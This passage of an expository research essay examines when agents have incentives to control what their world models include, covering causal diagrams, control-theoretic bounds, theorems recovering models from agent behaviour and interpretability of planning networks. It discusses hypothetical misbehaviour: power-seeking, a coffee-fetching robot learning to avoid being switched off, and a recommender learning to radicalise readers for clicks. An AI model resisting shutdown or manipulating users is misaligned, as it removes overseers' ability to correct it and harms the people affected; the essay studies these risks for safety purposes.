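The system could not tell from a record of successful predictions that publishing them contributes to bankruptcies, because it predicts bankruptcy for companies in trouble, and these often fail anyway. To isolate the effect of publication, engineers could publish a random half of its bankruptcy predictions and keep the rest secret. If 30% of the companies failed after published predictions and only 20% after secret ones, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance, the system could infer that publication makes bankruptcy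 more likely. Once its model included this effect, it would have an incentive to predict bankruptcies that its predictions would help cause.

### No link to utility

An agent may also know that it can change X but not that X matters. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) mentions a worker whose hostile manager gives them a low bonus. The worker blames their own lack of effort and so does not look for a better job. They know that a new job would mean a new manager, but they are missing the link from the manager to the bonus. The doctors in Panama were missing a similar link, from mosquitoes to yellow fever.

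The worker could discover the manager's effect on the bonus if the manager left and the bonus rose, or if a colleague on another team got a much larger bonus for similar work. The worker might also discover it by working harder and still getting a low bonus. But they may decide each year that they still haven't worked hard enough, which explains the low bonus without the manager.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø call this kind of situation a steady state. The agent takes the action that is best according to its beliefs, and then observes nothing that gives it a reason to change them. The governor's bounty was not a steady state, because it led to something he could not explain. If a gap in an agent's model leads it to avoid the action that would reveal the gap, the gap may remain forever.

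An agent that suspects its model is incomplete, as in Karni and Vierø's theory, might still try something new. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø give each action its own probability of leading to a surprise. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 9 points, and another action is worth nothing according to its model but has a 10% chance of leading to a surprise. Considering only this choice, the agent will try the other action if it values a surprise at more than 90 points. If the usual action were worth 1 point, the threshold would be 10 points. An agent that is doing well according to its own model therefore has less reason to find out what the model leaves out.

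All three gaps can look the same from outside, because in each case the agent leaves X alone. They differ in what information would change the agent's behaviour. Telling a robot that it can move a ball will not give it an incentive to do so if it thinks the ball is irrelevant. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses how to infer an agent's model by testing its behaviour under many different changes to its environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well observers can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that a world model guides the agent.

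### Controlling what does not matter

An agent can also make the opposite error and try to control something because of a path that exists only in its diagram. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø invent a tribe, the Aitions, who perform a ritual every morning because they believe their god would otherwise stop the sun from rising. They value performing the ritual and seeing the sun rise at 9 points, and skipping the ritual and seeing no sunrise at 0. Skipping it once would show them their mistake, but they are certain that the only result would be no sunrise. So they perform the ritual every day and never see anything that contradicts their belief.

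Controlling the wrong thing can also lead to unstable behaviour. Another example amounts to an agent choosing between two levers, left and right. It believes that one lever works 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both work 50% of the time. After pulling the right lever enough times, the agent concludes that the left one must be better. After enough pulls of the left lever, it concludes the reverse. It keeps switching forever because it never considers that the levers might be equally good.

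In a puzzle by the economist Ran Spiegler, which Ambuehl and colleagues describe, a person mistakes a harmless symptom for the cause of a disease. A dietary supplement hides the symptom but has no effect on the disease. The true and believed diagrams are:

- true: supplement → symptom ← disease
- believed: supplement → symptom → disease.

In the diagram of the person's beliefs, a path leads from the supplement through the symptom to the disease, so the person has an incentive to control the symptom.

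For example, suppose the person has the disease on half of all days, whatever they take. The symptom appears whenever they have the disease and have not taken the supplement. If they take the supplement on a random half of days, the symptom appears on a quarter of all days, and they have the disease on all of those days. They have the disease on a third of the remaining days.

The person reads these figures as the effect of the symptom. They think that taking the supplement prevents the symptom and leaves a 1/3 chance of disease. Without the supplement, they have a 1/2 chance of the symptom, so they think their chance of disease is

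1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The supplement therefore seems to reduce the chance of disease by 1/3. If they lose 12 points when they get the disease, that looks like a benefit of 4 points. If taking the supplement also means losing 4 points, they are indifferent, which is consistent with taking it half the time.

If they took it less often, the symptom would seem a stronger cause of the disease, and the apparent benefit would rise to as much as 6 points, whereas it would fall to about 3 if they took it nearly every day. They therefore tend to return to taking the supplement on half of all days, although every dose wastes 4 points. They could discover the error by comparing how often they have the disease with and without the supplement, but Spiegler assumes that they never question their diagram.

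An agent with a wrong diagram can therefore put a lot of effort into controlling things that do not matter or do not even exist, and may disturb unmodelled objects as a side effect.

### Power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that certain things would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, is one reason researchers worry that AI systems will seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

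An agent may also not pursue something useful because its model leaves out how that thing would help it reach its goal. Someone who did not know that banks contained money would have no reason to rob one, even if they had no moral objection to robbery. An agent has an incentive to control a source of power only if its model includes a path from its decision through that source to its goal.

Several mathematical arguments for power-seeking build on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. These arguments aim to show that, for most possible goals, keeping its options open helps an agent. The results concern optimal behaviour in the actual environment, not in the agent's model of it, which may be incomplete.

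Suppose a robot has to choose between a corridor with one room and a corridor with three, and cannot come back. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best for its goal, the robot will choose the corridor with three rooms with probability 3/4. If its model leaves out two of those three rooms, each corridor seems to have one room, and the probability falls to 1/2. If its model leaves out all three, it will always choose the other corridor. The extra rooms give the robot a reason to choose their corridor only if its model includes them.

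Similarly, a coffee-fetching robot has no incentive to stop people from using its off switch if it has no variable for the switch, does not know that it can interfere, or does not realise that being off would prevent it from delivering the coffee. But a single observation might fill any one of these gaps. For example, if someone switches the robot off halfway to the kitchen and it later finds that the coffee never arrived, it can learn why the switch matters.

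Gaps of this kind are less likely in language models. Thorstad describes them as learning from text that covers nearly all areas of human knowledge, which includes a great deal about money, computers, people and off switches. He argues that this breadth helps the models recognise why people would object to a harmful plan. But it also means their designers can't assume they are ignorant of the usual sources of power.

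## How model coverage limits what an agent can learn to do

A robot whose model has no variable for the ball has no incentive to control it, but it also can't plan around the ball when it blocks the way. Leaving something out of a model can therefore make an agent worse at its job. Several theorems relate what an agent can achieve to what it knows about its surroundings, and they help determine which objects a capable agent can leave out of its model.

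### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that act without looking at a system (open-loop control) with controllers that look first (closed-loop control). They prove that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy a closed-loop controller removes from the system, and ΔH_open is the most any open-loop controller could remove. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which determines its action. Each bit of information the controller has about the system therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

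In the simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that doesn't observe the state can't reduce the entropy, because both states remain possible after either action. A controller that does observe it can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the system always ends up at 0. If 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start, the controller gains one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy.

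Touchette and Lloyd compare a feedback controller to Maxwell's demon. Suppose four particles are each independently equally likely to be in either of two compartments, so their arrangement has 4 bits of entropy. The demon can leave each particle where it is or move it to the other compartment. If it sees only three of the particles, it can remove at most 3 bits.

*Proof Explained*, a forum post, goes through the proof. *Proof Explained* starts with only those occasions on which the controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions, it does the same thing as a blind controller that always takes c, so it can't remove more entropy than the best blind controller:

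H(X | C = c) − H(X′ | C = c) ≤ ΔH_open,

where X′ is the state after the action. Averaging over the actions gives H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ ΔH_open. Adding I(X; C), which equals H(X) − H(X | C), to both sides gives

H(X) − H(X′ | C) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | C), and the theorem follows.

The blind controller in this comparison can start from any distribution of states, not just the one the sighted controller faces. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper on the same result, explains that this is necessary because looking changes the distribution of states that each action works on.

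The choice of baseline can make the bound loose. In an example from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer picks a random five-digit binary string and a player tries to guess it. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the string it picked otherwise. The output has 4.94 bits of entropy if the player sees none of the digits before guessing, 2.83 if the player sees four, and 0 if the player sees all five.

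The player who sees four digits removes 5 − 2.83 = 2.17 bits of entropy. A blind player could remove 1 bit if the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111. Someone who knows only how much entropy the player removed can therefore infer that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually had 4.

Having information doesn't guarantee control. A player who sees all five digits and always enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of information but removes no entropy. The theorem concerns knowledge of the current state, but a controller also needs to know what its actions do. *Proof Explained* lists a similar theorem about knowledge of the dynamics as a question for further work.

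Some control requires no information about the state. Earplugs, unlike noise-cancelling headphones, reduce noise without having to detect it. A robot that could tilt the floor so that the ball always rolled into the same corner would remove all 3 bits of entropy from the ball's position without knowing where the ball was. But a robot that judged its actions by its model would have a reason to tilt the floor only if the model included the ball.

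Other systems require the controller to keep gaining information. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If every available action at least doubles the range of positions an object might occupy, the controller has to gain at least one bit per step to stop that range from growing.

### A demon that watches only the door

*Do-Divergence*, another forum post, proves a related bound using the demon's observations and actions. It compares a demon that sorts molecules by sight with one that opens and closes the door in the same patterns, equally often, but regardless of what it sees. If P is the distribution of final positions for the first demon and P_blind is the distribution for the second,

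KL(P ‖ P_blind) ≤ I(A; O),

where A stands for the actions and O for the observations. The only difference between the two demons is whether actions depend on observations, which amounts to exactly I(A; O) bits. Considering only the final positions can't make the difference any larger.

After blind sorting, each of n molecules is equally likely to be on either side, so the chance of finding them all on the right is 1 in 2ⁿ. If the sighted demon always gets them all to the right, the divergence is n bits. Sorting 100 molecules perfectly therefore requires at least 100 bits of mutual information between what the demon sees and what it does.

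A commenter on the post asks why the demon can't watch only a small area around the door. It can, and the theorem still holds, because the demon can collect the information gradually as molecules approach, without a map of the whole container. The bound limits how much information the demon uses but doesn't determine how the demon represents it. A simple mechanism connecting a sensor to the door might do the same job.

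### The good regulator theorem

Many researchers cite a theorem from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) as proof that control requires a model. The theorem is about regulators, which keep some outcome steady while conditions vary. In the usual example, the outside temperature varies, a thermostat responds, and the two together determine the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby say their result shows that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have matching structures.

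As Richens and colleagues point out, the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of the outcome has a deterministic policy. Suppose a thermostat sometimes turns on the heating and sometimes doesn't at the same outside temperature. If both actions lead to the same room temperature, the randomness is unnecessary. If they lead to different temperatures, the thermostat could make the room more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common room temperature. The "model" is just the resulting rule that assigns an action to each state.

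This argument doesn't require different states to get different actions. The robot that tilts the floor does the same thing wherever the ball is, so its policy contains no information about the ball's position, even though it is a perfect regulator and couldn't be simpler. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics.

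Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. The theorem relies on this interpretation and does not require finding a separate model inside the agent.

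### Finding a model in an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by considering agents that can achieve many different goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. They make no assumptions about how the agent works or was trained.

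A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ, a form of regret, measures how far its chance of success falls below the best possible, as a fraction of that best chance. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The agent has to meet this standard on every goal up to a given depth.

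To find out what such an agent knows about pushing the ball, we could offer it a choice between two ways to succeed:

- flash a light, then push the ball ten times from the same spot, with at most k pushes sending it into the corner
- beep, then push the ball ten times from the same spot, with more than k pushes sending it into the corner.

The agent's first action commits it to one of these, so it should choose the more likely one. Suppose each push has a 0.3 chance of sending the ball into the corner. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent will therefore beep when k is 2 and flash the light when k is 3. We can estimate the probability as 3/10 from this switch. We only need to know the first action the agent would choose for each k, so it doesn't have to state a probability or even push the ball.

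By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, Richens and colleagues can reconstruct all the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but their Theorem 1 limits the resulting error. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

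The error in the probabilities an agent encodes shrinks as its failure rate falls or its goals get longer. Even an agent that fails often must encode accurate probabilities if its guarantee covers long enough goals.

### How much the bound allows an agent to miss

Take a goal depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1. Each attempt has two subgoals (making the push from the right spot, then getting the specified result) and the first action adds one more, so depth 51 allows 25 attempts. For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most

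√(0.5 ÷ (50 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.105.

For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is

√(0.0198 ÷ (50 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.021,

which is twice the probability itself. The estimate could therefore be zero, and the event could be missing from the recovered model altogether.

The following table gives the largest possible error at other depths, with the same failure rate.

| True probability | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
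|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have the same bounds as those in the first column if its guarantee extended to depth 451.

An agent's model can leave out the event with probability 0.01 without affecting the agent's choices on these goals. The event has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so "at most k" is the right bet for every k, and an agent that thinks the event is impossible will always make that bet. On these goals, an agent could ignore any event with a probability of up to about 0.029 and still keep its failure rate within 0.1.

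Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited goal depth may not need to learn some rare transitions. But the agent's guarantee also covers goals other than the either-or goals. Suppose the only way to get a ball off a shelf is a push that works 1% of the time. The best agent is certain to get the ball down eventually, because it can keep trying with no time limit. An agent that assigns the push zero chance of working may not try it. So even if the either-or goals don't reveal a rare event, a goal that depends on the event can require the agent to act as if it were possible.

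### Twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these amounts.

| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
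|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking about longer goals helped much more when the agents had more training. After 500 training steps, the agents' knowledge was poor, and asking about longer goals could not reveal probabilities they had not learned.

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the better-trained agents, which suggests that good average performance may be enough for recovery. However, the agents planned with explicit models that the procedure could not access, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents built without an explicit model acquire one.

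Richens and colleagues show that if an agent chooses well according to its own model, instead of according to the real environment, the same questions reveal that model, including its mistakes, with the same error bound. In principle, engineers could use this to check the model for gaps, but they would need to express the questions in terms the agent can interpret. An agent with no variable for the ball couldn't interpret a goal about the ball.

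### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that no other method could derive one from the agent's policy. They consider myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy gives no information about the value of any transition probability.

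Suppose a robot wants the ball to be in the corner after one push, and it always pushes with its left arm. This is optimal whether both arms work 90% of the time or only 10%, because the robot only needs to know which action is at least as good as the others. With a longer goal, it might have to choose between pushing the ball several times and fetching help, and that choice would depend on how often a push works.

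In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) connects this to the flaw in the good regulator theorem. A constant policy can be enough for immediate control, but it fails once an agent has to coordinate several steps.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

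Randomness makes it harder to infer what an agent knows. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between flashing and beeping, and then carries out its choice as well as possible, will succeed at least half as often as the best agent. Its choices reveal nothing, so Cifuentes requires a failure rate below 1/2. For m attempts, the error is then at most

√(2p(1 − p)L ÷ m) + 2L ÷ 3m + 1 ÷ m,

where L = ln(2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ)). With 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to 0.19 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.087 for a probability of 0.01. The second figure is almost nine times the probability itself, so these goals leave even more room for a random agent to miss rare events.

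The same bound holds if the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to what happens in the real environment and have no time limit, so the agent needs knowledge only to choose its first action. After that, it can act at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, whether or not it notices them.

Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if the agent had to act quickly. It also fails if the agent's goals refer only to its observations. If every state looks the same, such an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. So a robot whose goals concern only its camera images can achieve them perfectly without a variable for the ball, if the ball never affects those images.

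Simpler goals can also reveal a model. The goal with ten pushes combines many sequences, since three successes alone can occur in 120 orders. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as succeeding on r attempts in a row or failing on s attempts in a row. For agents that don't act at random and have a failure rate below 1/2, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to (log m)/m as the number of attempts, m, grows.

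### Average performance and memory

Engineers can rarely guarantee that an agent will do well on every goal, but they can measure its average performance. Nayebi proves results about agents with low average regret, using bets on what the agent will observe after a fixed sequence of actions.

Suppose turning left will bring the ball into view with probability 0.8. The best policy is to bet that it will. If an agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret is

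w × 4d ÷ (1 + 2d),

where d is the distance between the event's probability and 1/2. Here d is 0.3, so an agent that makes the wrong bet 20% of the time has a regret of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. An agent with low average regret can't often be wrong about events that are far from a coin toss.

These bets show which outcome the agent considers more likely, but not by how much. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same bet. Nayebi proves that we can recover the probabilities by also asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. If it prefers betting on the event to a lottery with a 0.7 chance but not to one with a 0.8 chance, its estimate is probably between the two.

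The bets also show what an agent has to remember. Suppose a robot has seen the ball roll out of view to the left in one episode and to the right in another, and its latest image is the same in both. Turning left will reveal the ball with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the robot's memory is identical in both cases, it has to bet the same way. A bet that is right for one is wrong for the other, so its average regret over the two cases is

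1/2 × (4 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.44.

Tossing a coin gives the same average. To do better, the robot has to remember something about where the ball went.

If only 1% of the tests involved cases like these, however, forgetting the ball would add just 0.0044 to the robot's average regret. The robot can therefore have low average regret even if it completely fails to track an object that few tests involve.

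*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also examines what information an agent's memory must contain. Earlier theorems assume that the agent knows which task or environment it faces. In this paper, the agent sees only its own history, so anything it knows about the current environment must be implicit in its memory of that history.

### From a world model to an incentive

Even perfect transition probabilities do not always determine an agent's incentives. Carey and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by asking what a variable would have been if the agent had acted differently in the same situation. Nayebi shows that questions involving the results of two different actions at once generally can't be answered from transition probabilities.

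For example, suppose a robot earns a point if a ball and a lamp end up on the same side of a room. If it presses a green button, a hidden coin toss puts both on the left or both on the right. If it presses a red button, the lamp always goes left, and the ball is equally likely to go either way. The robot presses green, which always earns the point.

If the coin toss puts the ball on the same side whichever button the robot presses, then pressing red would have left the ball where it was, and the robot has no incentive to control the ball. If the red button instead reverses the ball's side, then pressing it would have put the ball on the opposite side from where the green button put the lamp, so by Carey and colleagues' definition the robot does have an incentive to control the ball. The transition probabilities and the robot's best choice are the same in both cases.

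Finding that an agent's policy encodes an object's behaviour therefore does not by itself show that the agent has an incentive to control the object. Richens and colleagues likewise warn that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its encoded model to plan.

### Gaps limit competence, and competence closes gaps

These results imply that an agent whose incomplete model treats two states as the same can't reliably achieve goals that require it to tell them apart. Richens and colleagues argue that training an agent to achieve a wide range of real-world goals must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the relevant part of the world, which may be complex, unpredictable and open to outside influences.

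*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally can't be competent at everything if the world is much bigger than the agent. The paper instead considers agents that are capable in only some areas. Such an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for the goals it can achieve, so its model may have large gaps elsewhere.

The results also mean that training an agent to do more things tends to close gaps in its model. The proof of Theorem 1 needs only a small set of simple goals for each transition, so harmless tasks may be enough to teach an agent about an object. If a robot can predict where its pushes will send a ball, its policy contains information that it could also use to block a door with it, even if its designers left door-blocking out of its training.

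Theorem 1 assumes that the agent is competent at goals involving every transition in the environment, including the ball's. It therefore does not show that an agent must model the ball, or any other object designers would like it to ignore, if the agent is competent at everything except goals about that object. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

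### Objects that can stay unmodelled

An agent can leave an object out of its model if its goals don't involve the object or anything the object affects. A delivery robot doesn't need to model a ball that stays in a sealed room, but it may need to model one that sometimes blocks a corridor, depending on how often this happens and what else the robot could do.

Suppose the corridor always gets the robot to its destination unless the ball is in the way, and a longer route works 70% of the time. The ball blocks the corridor half the time. A robot that doesn't distinguish between the two cases does best to take the longer route every time, and succeeds 70% of the time. A robot that checks for the ball can use the corridor when it is clear and the longer route when it isn't, which gives it a success rate of

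0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%.

Compared with this, the first robot's failure rate is 1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.18. A robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 must therefore respond to whether the corridor is clear. If the ball blocked the corridor less than about 14% of the time, the robot could always take the corridor and stay within the limit.

If the robot could also push the ball out of the way, the best possible success rate would be 100%. The robot could then ignore the ball only if the ball blocked the corridor no more than 10% of the time. Letting an agent control an object can therefore increase the performance it loses by leaving that object out of its model.

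In either case, the robot's model could include a variable for whether the corridor is clear instead of one for the ball, and the robot could still learn to clear the corridor by pushing forward.

An agent can also do without a model of situations that never arise from its own behaviour. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller can either reset a hidden binary digit at random or hold it fixed, and gets an imperfect reading of it each time. Holding the digit indefinitely would keep adding readings, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. This controller never holds the digit more than twice in a row, so a finite model can predict everything that happens to it. But that model would not cover what happened if the controller started holding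 the digit for longer.

Similar arithmetic applies to an off switch. Suppose people switch off a coffee-fetching robot during 1% of its deliveries, and each interruption counts as a failure. A robot that does nothing to prevent this but is otherwise perfect has a failure rate of 0.01, compared with 0 for one that also prevents every interruption. If people switched it off during 20% of its deliveries, its failure rate would be 0.2. To reduce this to 0.1, the robot would have to prevent or avoid some of the interruptions. It might still not need to represent the switch or the people who use it. If they were in the lobby, for example, it could learn that deliveries through the lobby often fail and take another route.

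## Control without representation

If people in the lobby sometimes switch off a coffee-fetching robot, the robot can learn to avoid the lobby and so be switched off less often, even if it has no variable for the people or the switch. By learning which routes work, it has gained some control over something outside its model. The thesis that agents have no incentive to control what they do not model does not rule this out, because it applies only to agents that judge their actions by their models. Many AI systems learn from results instead, and some contain models that nobody built into them.

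### Posts and clicks

Suppose a recommender can show calm or provocative posts. People click on calm posts 30% of the time. A provocative post has an 80% chance of making its reader extreme. Extreme readers then click on it 50% of the time and other readers 20% of the time, so the click rate for provocative posts is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%.

The recommender stores only the average click rate for each of the two kinds of post. Apart from occasional experiments, it shows whichever kind has the higher average. After about 100 posts of each kind, the difference is usually clear. From then on, it shows mostly provocative posts and makes most of its readers extreme, even though it has no variable for their opinions.

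Provocative posts get more clicks than calm ones only because they change readers' opinions. If they did not change opinions, 20% of readers would click on them, and calm posts would do better. The real situation therefore has a path from posts through opinions to clicks. A diagram of what the recommender records has an arrow straight from posts to clicks and contains no opinions to control.

This recommender is a simple case of model-free reinforcement learning. *World Models* distinguishes model-based methods, which emphasise learning how the environment changes, from model-free methods, which emphasise learning which action brings the most reward. The recommender's reward comes from real clicks. Real opinions affect those clicks, so they shape what the recommender learns.

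Leaving opinions out of the model still matters when circumstances change. Suppose readers become immune to provocation after the recommender has shown 1,000 provocative posts and received 440 clicks. The click rate drops to 20%, but the running average stays above 30% until the recommender has shown another 1,400 posts. A recommender that modelled opinions could switch as soon as it detected that opinions had stopped changing. It could also predict that a new kind of post would make readers extreme, whereas the simple recommender would have to try it and see.

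### Where the reward comes from

IC2 has no equivalent of the real clicks, because Rhinehart and colleagues calculate the reward entirely from the model's beliefs. Trial and error therefore will not teach the agent to control an object that never affects those beliefs.

An agent can have an incentive to control something it does not model if that thing affects something it does model. The control policy in IC2 learns from real episodes, not imagined ones, so it learns from what actually happens to the modelled variables. Suppose an agent models clicks but not opinions, and is rewarded when clicks are predictable. The entropy of a click is 0.88 bits with calm posts and 0.99 bits with provocative ones, so the agent does best by showing calm posts. But if extreme readers clicked 95% of the time instead of 50%, the overall click rate for provocative posts would be 80%, and the entropy would fall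 to 0.72 bits. The agent could then learn to make its readers extreme because their clicks would be easier to predict.

A similar problem can affect the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictions must be about the original user and exclude the effects of earlier posts. A predictor that learned from the recommender's own records would predict a click rate of 44% for provocative posts. The recommender's reward would then include the clicks gained by changing opinions, even though neither the predictor nor the recommender had a variable for opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. That would help if opinions changed gradually over many posts, but not in this example, where one post is enough to change them.

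### Robots without models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that a robot can use the world as its own model by sensing it repeatedly instead of consulting a stored description. One of his robots avoided obstacles by treating each sonar reading as a push away from whatever had reflected the sound. It moved in the direction of the combined push and needed no list of obstacles.

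A robot like this could also control a ball. Suppose it turns towards anything red, drives forward until it hits a wall, and then backs away. If the only red thing in the room is a ball, the robot will keep pushing the ball against the walls. Its designer may have wanted this, but the robot never predicts where the ball will go.

We can check that the robot has no model of the ball by reading its rules. A trained network is harder to check, because training may produce a component for making predictions even if engineers didn't include one. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) calls it contentious whether networks that learn to navigate encode the layout of their surroundings or just store associations between stimuli and responses.

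### A plan inside a model-free network

Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from 250 million moves on an 8 × 8 board. The network has a memory that carries over between moves and runs three rounds of computation before each move, but it has no separate world model.

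Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They used linear probes, simple classifiers for reading a particular fact from a network's activity. The main probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. They did far better than similar probes that received the board itself, so the network had computed something about the future that was not easy to read off the board.

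The network also seemed to improve its plans when it had more time. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five moves of a level, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The plans the probes read from its memory became more accurate over those rounds.

A probe may find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's memory so that the probes decoded a plan to take the long route. The table compares how often the network solved the level by the long route after these alterations and after random ones of a similar size.

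| Layer altered | Player's route, using probes | Player's route, random | Box's route, using probes | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random alterations varied widely, but the probes did better in every case, so the network's plans influence what it does. The term "model-free" describes how the network learned and is a poor guide to what it contains.

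Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the connections inside a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They found that 59 of these channels store planned paths. For example, one channel might be active on the squares from which a box will move right. Connections between the channels extend each path one square at a time in the direction of movement, and other signals stop the path at walls. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model because the connections encode how each move changes a position.

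Erasing what the path channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level.

A model is easy to find in Sokoban because the player can see the whole board and nothing moves by chance. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) gives some evidence of prediction in another setting. It reports that simple decoders could use a foraging agent's present memory to recover its position up to 50–100 steps into the past and future.

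### Learning to model what you can control

Whether a network can control something may affect whether the network learns to model it. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) trained networks to play a cooking game with a partner. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and others at serving soup. Each network received rewards for soup and had no component for modelling its partner, but it could tell the partner which job to do.

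Probes could read the partner's speed at each job from the network's memory, and they became more accurate as the episode went on. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained a network that had the same variety of partners but could not direct them. The probes found much less information about the partners in this network, even less than in a network that had trained with only one partner but could direct it.

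These results suggest that being able to control something useful can lead an agent to model it. Designers who leave an object out of an agent's model should not expect it to stay out if the agent can affect the object and the object affects the reward.

*Convergence Towards World-Models*, an online essay, predicts more broadly that a system under selection pressure will tend to learn as many features of its environment as it can, because it starts out not knowing which ones matter. It argues that even a crude rule that survives because it works carries some information about how the environment produces rewards. It adds that the further an action is from its reward, the more variables the system has to consider. This fits the Sokoban results and the theorem by Richens and colleagues that an agent able to achieve enough long goals must encode an accurate model. But the networks that couldn't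 direct their partners learned much less about them, despite having the same chance to, so training seems to favour information that the network can use.

### When we can say that a model leaves something out

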